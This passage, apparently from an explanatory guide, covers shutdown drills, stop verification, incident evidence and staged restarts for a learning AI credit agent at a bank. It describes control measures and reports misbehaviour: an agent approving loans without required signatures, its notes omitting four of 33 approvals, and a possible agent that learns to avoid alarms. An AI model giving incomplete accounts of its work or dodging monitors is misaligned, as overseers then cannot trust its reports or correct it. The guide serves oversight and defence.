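| Absent decision-maker | Ask the risk officer on duty not to answer | The alert reaches a deputy within ten minutes, and the deputy knows that she may stop the agent |

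An expired login is easy to overlook because nobody uses it between emergencies. The last drill works best at an awkward hour and without warning. RTS 6 similarly requires trading firms to test periodically whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours. Firms must also plan for losing systems, staff, suppliers or data, and test their continuity arrangements every year.

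Stopping the agent can also trigger new activity. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a program that starts a task when the agent's regular signal stops. Staff can plant a harmless program of this kind in the test copy and check whether the shutdown procedure disables the program before stopping the agent.

### What to measure

The bank should start the clock when someone orders the stop and record four results:

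- **Time to the last new action:** how long until the last moment at which any system accepts a new command from the agent
- **Actions accepted after the stop:** the number and value of those commands
- **Unfinished actions left:** how many actions are still incomplete when the wind-down ends
- **Time to a working fallback:** how long until the replacement correctly decides its first request

In the earlier example of the lost message, the payment gateway could accept commands for another 13 minutes. If the other four systems stopped immediately, the average stopping time would be under three minutes, which would hide the problem. The bank should therefore report the slowest system's stopping time, not the average.

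These figures should come from the systems that received the commands. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at a security company recommends treating the receiving system's log as evidence and the agent's own account only as a claim. The bank also has to correct for clock errors, since a slow clock can make a payment accepted after the stop look as if it was accepted before.

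After the stop, staff should send each system a harmless command under the agent's old permission and confirm that the system rejects it. A lack of activity in the log is weak evidence that the stop worked, because the agent may have had nothing to do.

Lu recommends that an independent verifier check for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. Neither the agent nor the software that carried out the stop should be able to change the verifier's criteria or records. In an emergency, this check should come after the stop so as not to delay it. The bank can test the verifier by leaving one harmless program running and seeing whether the verifier finds it.

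### When a result goes out of date

A drill tests the stop only for the tools and permissions the agent had that day. Suppose the stop passes a drill every month, but after the sixth the bank lets the agent issue payment cards. None of those six drills tested whether the card system will refuse the agent after a stop. The new tool may also affect other systems, for example by filling a queue they share or starting scheduled jobs that the shutdown program doesn't cover.

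Each drill result should therefore name the version tested. Any new tool or permission should require a new drill before the agent uses it, as should any change to the broker's interface. Lu similarly calls for new checks after any change to the relevant configuration.

Nightly learning matters less if the receiving systems enforce the stop, because a ledger that rejects permission 41 will do so whatever the agent has learned. Learning can still change how much work the agent leaves unfinished, so the bank should repeat that measurement regularly.

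### What a clean record proves

If a stop fails with probability *p*, the chance that it works in all of *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at one trial a month |
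|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 1 year |
| 52 | 5.6% | Over 4 years |
| 365 | 0.8% | 30 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 years |

After twelve monthly drills without a failure, the bank still can't rule out that about one stop in five would fail. If one of the twelve had failed, it couldn't rule out a failure rate as high as 34%. The bank should then fix the fault and restart the count, because the earlier drills tested the stop as it was before the fix.

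Drills are much better at finding faults that are always present than faults that occur intermittently. If an emergency login has expired, the first drill that uses it will fail. A stop that fails half the time has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing twelve monthly drills, but one that fails a tenth of the time has a 28% chance. Monthly drills are worth running to find constant faults and measure delays, but they can't show that a stop is highly reliable.

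The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and run under the conditions the bank will face in an emergency. Running 3,000 tests in one afternoon doesn't meet those assumptions, because they all share the same network, software and staff.

### Frequent component tests

Automated tests can provide more trials. The earlier reliability example assumed that the main way of stopping the agent works 99% of the time in each system and the backup works 95% of the time. Supporting the first figure takes 299 trials without a failure, and supporting the second takes 59. Hourly tests could supply either number in less than two weeks. A year of hourly tests without a failure would put the upper bound on one system's failure rate at about 0.03%.

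However, these tests cover only the easiest part of the stop. The emergency login that people would need may expire while software automatically renews the test credential. The tests also tend to run when the network is healthy and the queues are short. If each of the five systems failed 0.03% of the time, all five would stop the agent in over 99.8% of cases. But if the risk officer misses one call in 20 and nobody takes over, the stop as a whole would work at most 95% of the time.

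Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, found a similar gap in desktop software for running agents. The software passed a scripted test of the main rule, that no new tool or request may start after a stop, but failed the checklist item on stopping, which covered more than that rule. It also had two modes, and the default tests passed while 32 recorded baselines and six test files for the other mode were failing unnoticed. The software was Joshi's own and no second person checked the assessment, so the results don't indicate how common such gaps are. For a bank, they are a good reason to test every route by which the agent actually runs.

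### The restart procedure

After a real stop, the bank can restart the agent in this order:

1. Staff freeze learning and copy the logs, weights, memory and queues before repairing anything.
2. They reconcile the records of all five systems and settle unfinished actions, using the compensating steps they prepared.
3. They identify the cause and check whether other agents share it.
4. They choose the version to restore.
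5. They repeat the shadow test and check that the monitors and the stop work.
6. A named person outside the team that runs the agent approves the restart, and the bank records the decision.
7. The agent returns under tight limits, with learning off.

The first step is easy to skip when customers are waiting. But if staff begin by deleting a suspect memory, they can no longer test whether it caused the fault. Perez points out that cutting the power can also corrupt the logs.

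In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent exceeds its instructions. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but much of the advice suits a bank. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the evidence to keep includes tool calls that the controls rejected, which can show what the agent was trying to do. The article also advises companies to reconcile this record-keeping with their privacy and data-retention rules before an incident.

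ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. The bank therefore needs a record of the agent's inputs and actions at the time.

The bank should also keep its logs long enough to investigate errors that surface late. The TechRadar article cites a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police and that went undetected for 72 days. If a bank deleted its logs after 60 days, it would have no record of an error discovered that late. In lending, a bad decision may come to light only when the borrower defaults, so the bank should keep the logs at least until then. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine what logs and forensic evidence AI incidents require, so more detailed guidance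 may follow.

Lenders can use a reconciliation rule from trading. RTS 6 requires a firm to compare its own logs with information from trading venues, brokers and clearing firms, in real time when they provide it in real time. The credit-line bank can match each action's number across its own four systems and the broker's records.

To identify the cause, staff can run the saved copy of the faulty agent many times, with and without the suspected fault. If they use another model to help, the agencies' practices recommend choosing one from a different model family and having people verify the key facts. A model from the same family might make the same mistake as the agent.

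In addition to tests of the repaired agent, the agencies recommend replaying the incident to verify that the strengthened controls would have caught it. The bank needs the faulty version of the agent for this test, because the repaired one shouldn't repeat the error that the controls are meant to catch. ESMA similarly expects trading firms to retest their order checks after an event that suggests the checks may not be working as designed.

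A learning agent's recovery also shouldn't reinforce the behavior that caused the incident or make future faults harder to detect. The practices call this "training-safe recovery". For example, penalizing the agent for every alarm might teach it to avoid alarms instead of bad loans.

None of the forty instruments in Perez's survey specifies who may authorize a return to service or on what evidence. Perez describes the return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as a template for reopening in stages. The US government had cited a way around the model's safeguards, and Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block that method. After the government validated the fix, Anthropic restored access step by step.

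The bank should record who approved the restart, what evidence that person saw, what risks remain and what would make the bank suspend the agent again.

### Unexplained faults and false alarms

The bank can treat an alarm as false only if it can explain why the alarm went off while the agent was working properly. For example, a logging error may have counted every approval twice. The bank can then correct the monitor, settle any unfinished actions and restart the same version without another shadow test. It should still record the event.

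If the agent did something wrong and nobody knows why, the bank shouldn't restart the same version, even if it now behaves well. If the fault appears on average one day in 30, a week of shadow testing has a 79% chance of missing it, and it would take about 90 clean days to reduce that chance to 5%. The bank can instead return to an earlier version if it has evidence that this version doesn't share the fault. It should keep limits low and learning off, and people should approve any action that resembles the ones that went wrong. If the bank can't find an unaffected version, it should keep using its fallback.

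Sometimes staff can't explain the alarm or find anything wrong with the agent. In the earlier example, an alarm meant a 15% chance of a real fault, and the bank's threshold for suspending the agent was 10%. If the investigation finds four out of five real faults, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 3.5%. Restarting under limits is then reasonable, but the bank should record the alarm as unexplained. If it records the alarm as false, staff may overlook a pattern if it happens again.

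### One incident from alarm to restoration

Suppose the credit-line agent has been running for 40 days since its last review. The bank requires a second signature before raising the credit line of any firm under two years old. On Monday, a loan officer waives the requirement for one bakery. That night, the agent's learning process generalizes from the exception and records in the agent's memory that young firms no longer need a second signature.

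The nightly test on stored applications doesn't catch the change because the bank stored only completed files. Every young firm in the test already has its second signature, so the note makes no difference.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 8:00 | The agent begins approving young firms without a second signature, adding about 20 approvals an hour |
| 9:30 | After 300 requests, the comparison with the reference copy raises an alarm and alerts the risk officer on duty |
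| 9:40 | The officer has read ten of the extra approvals, sees that all ten lack the signature, and orders a stop that also freezes learning |
| 9:42 | The bank's four systems have confirmed the stop, and the wind-down program has completed six unfinished approvals and cancelled a seventh that lacked the signature |
| 9:44 | The broker, which hasn't confirmed the stop, accepts one more loan offer |
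| 9:53 | The agent's lease at the broker expires, and the verifier finds no remaining access |
| 9:55 | A fixed scoring rule takes over, deciding about half of requests and holding the rest |
| 10:05 | Staff withdraw the late offer before the broker sells the loan |
| 10:15 | Staff finish copying the logs, weights, memory and queues |
| 12:00 | Reconciliation finds 33 approvals without a second signature, including the cancelled one |
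| 15:00 | Staff identify the note as the cause |
| 15:45 | The head of credit risk approves a restart with the approved policy |
| 16:00 | The approved policy takes 10% of requests, with learning off |
| Wednesday 8:00 | Its share rises to half |
| Thursday 8:00 | It takes all requests |

The systems accepted only one new action after the stop, four minutes after the order. The wind-down left no unfinished actions in the bank's own systems, though the late offer remained open at the broker until 10:05. The fallback took 15 minutes to start. These are good results, but the agent had already granted about $165,000 of credit without the required signature. It granted $150,000 of that before the alarm, so a faster stop would hardly have helped.

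The fixed limit of 150 approvals an hour didn't catch the fault, because the agent was making only 140. The comparison with the reference copy was more sensitive, but it allowed two extra percentage points and needed 300 requests to show with confidence that the difference was larger.

At noon, 32 of the 33 increases were still in place, and 12 customers had drawn a total of $37,000. The agent's notes mentioned only 29 of the 33, so the bank would have missed four if it had relied on them. The bank asked the 32 firms for the missing signature and cancelled the undrawn credit for those that couldn't provide it.

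To confirm the cause, staff ran the saved agent ten times on each of the 33 requests. The agent approved the request in 312 of the 330 runs with the note in its memory, and in none of the runs without it. Staff also checked the bank's other agents that use the same memory software.

The bank could have deleted the note and restarted Monday's version. But its nightly test had missed that note and might have missed others from the 40 nights of learning. So it restarted from the approved policy instead and gave up what the agent had learned since the review.

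That choice also shortened the shadow test. The reference copy had already been running the approved policy on live requests for 40 days, including about 250 a day from young firms without the signature. It correctly held all 10,000 of these, which puts the upper bound on its error rate for such cases at about 0.03%. The other 70,000 requests it handled in that time did not test this rule.

Before the restart, staff changed the ledger so that it rejects any increase for a young firm without a second signature on file. They replayed Tuesday morning in the test copy with the faulty agent, and the ledger blocked all 33 increases. They also added incomplete files to the stored applications. The learning process will stay off until it has run in shadow for a month and passed its own review.

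The fallback was the weakest part of the response. By Tuesday evening, about 800 requests were waiting because the fixed rule could handle only simple cases. The reference copy was already making correct decisions, but the bank had never tested it with permission to act. If drills had included a switch to the reference copy, most of those customers could have had an answer the same day.

### Evidence for the annual review

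Article 9 of RTS 6 requires trading firms to validate their algorithms, governance and continuity arrangements every year. Risk managers write a validation report, internal auditors check it, and senior management must approve it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies. ESMA expects the assessment to go through the regulation article by article, and it asks supervisors to check how firms have accounted for their use of AI. A template from the AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, follows the same structure, with separate entries for the kill function and business continuity.

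Lenders don't have to follow Article 9, but it gives their reviewers a useful model. For a learning agent, a reviewer should ask to see:

- the results of every drill, including failures, with the version and tools each one tested (Articles 12 and 14)
- a test of the stop at twice the peak volume (Article 10)
- every new tool or permission, who approved it, and the drill that followed (Articles 5 and 11)
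- the latest unannounced test of whether staff could reach someone with authority to stop the agent (Article 16)
- the reconciled records from each real stop (Article 17)
- the restart record for each suspension, including unexplained alarms (Articles 14 and 15)
- last year's deficiencies, with evidence that the repairs worked (Article 9)
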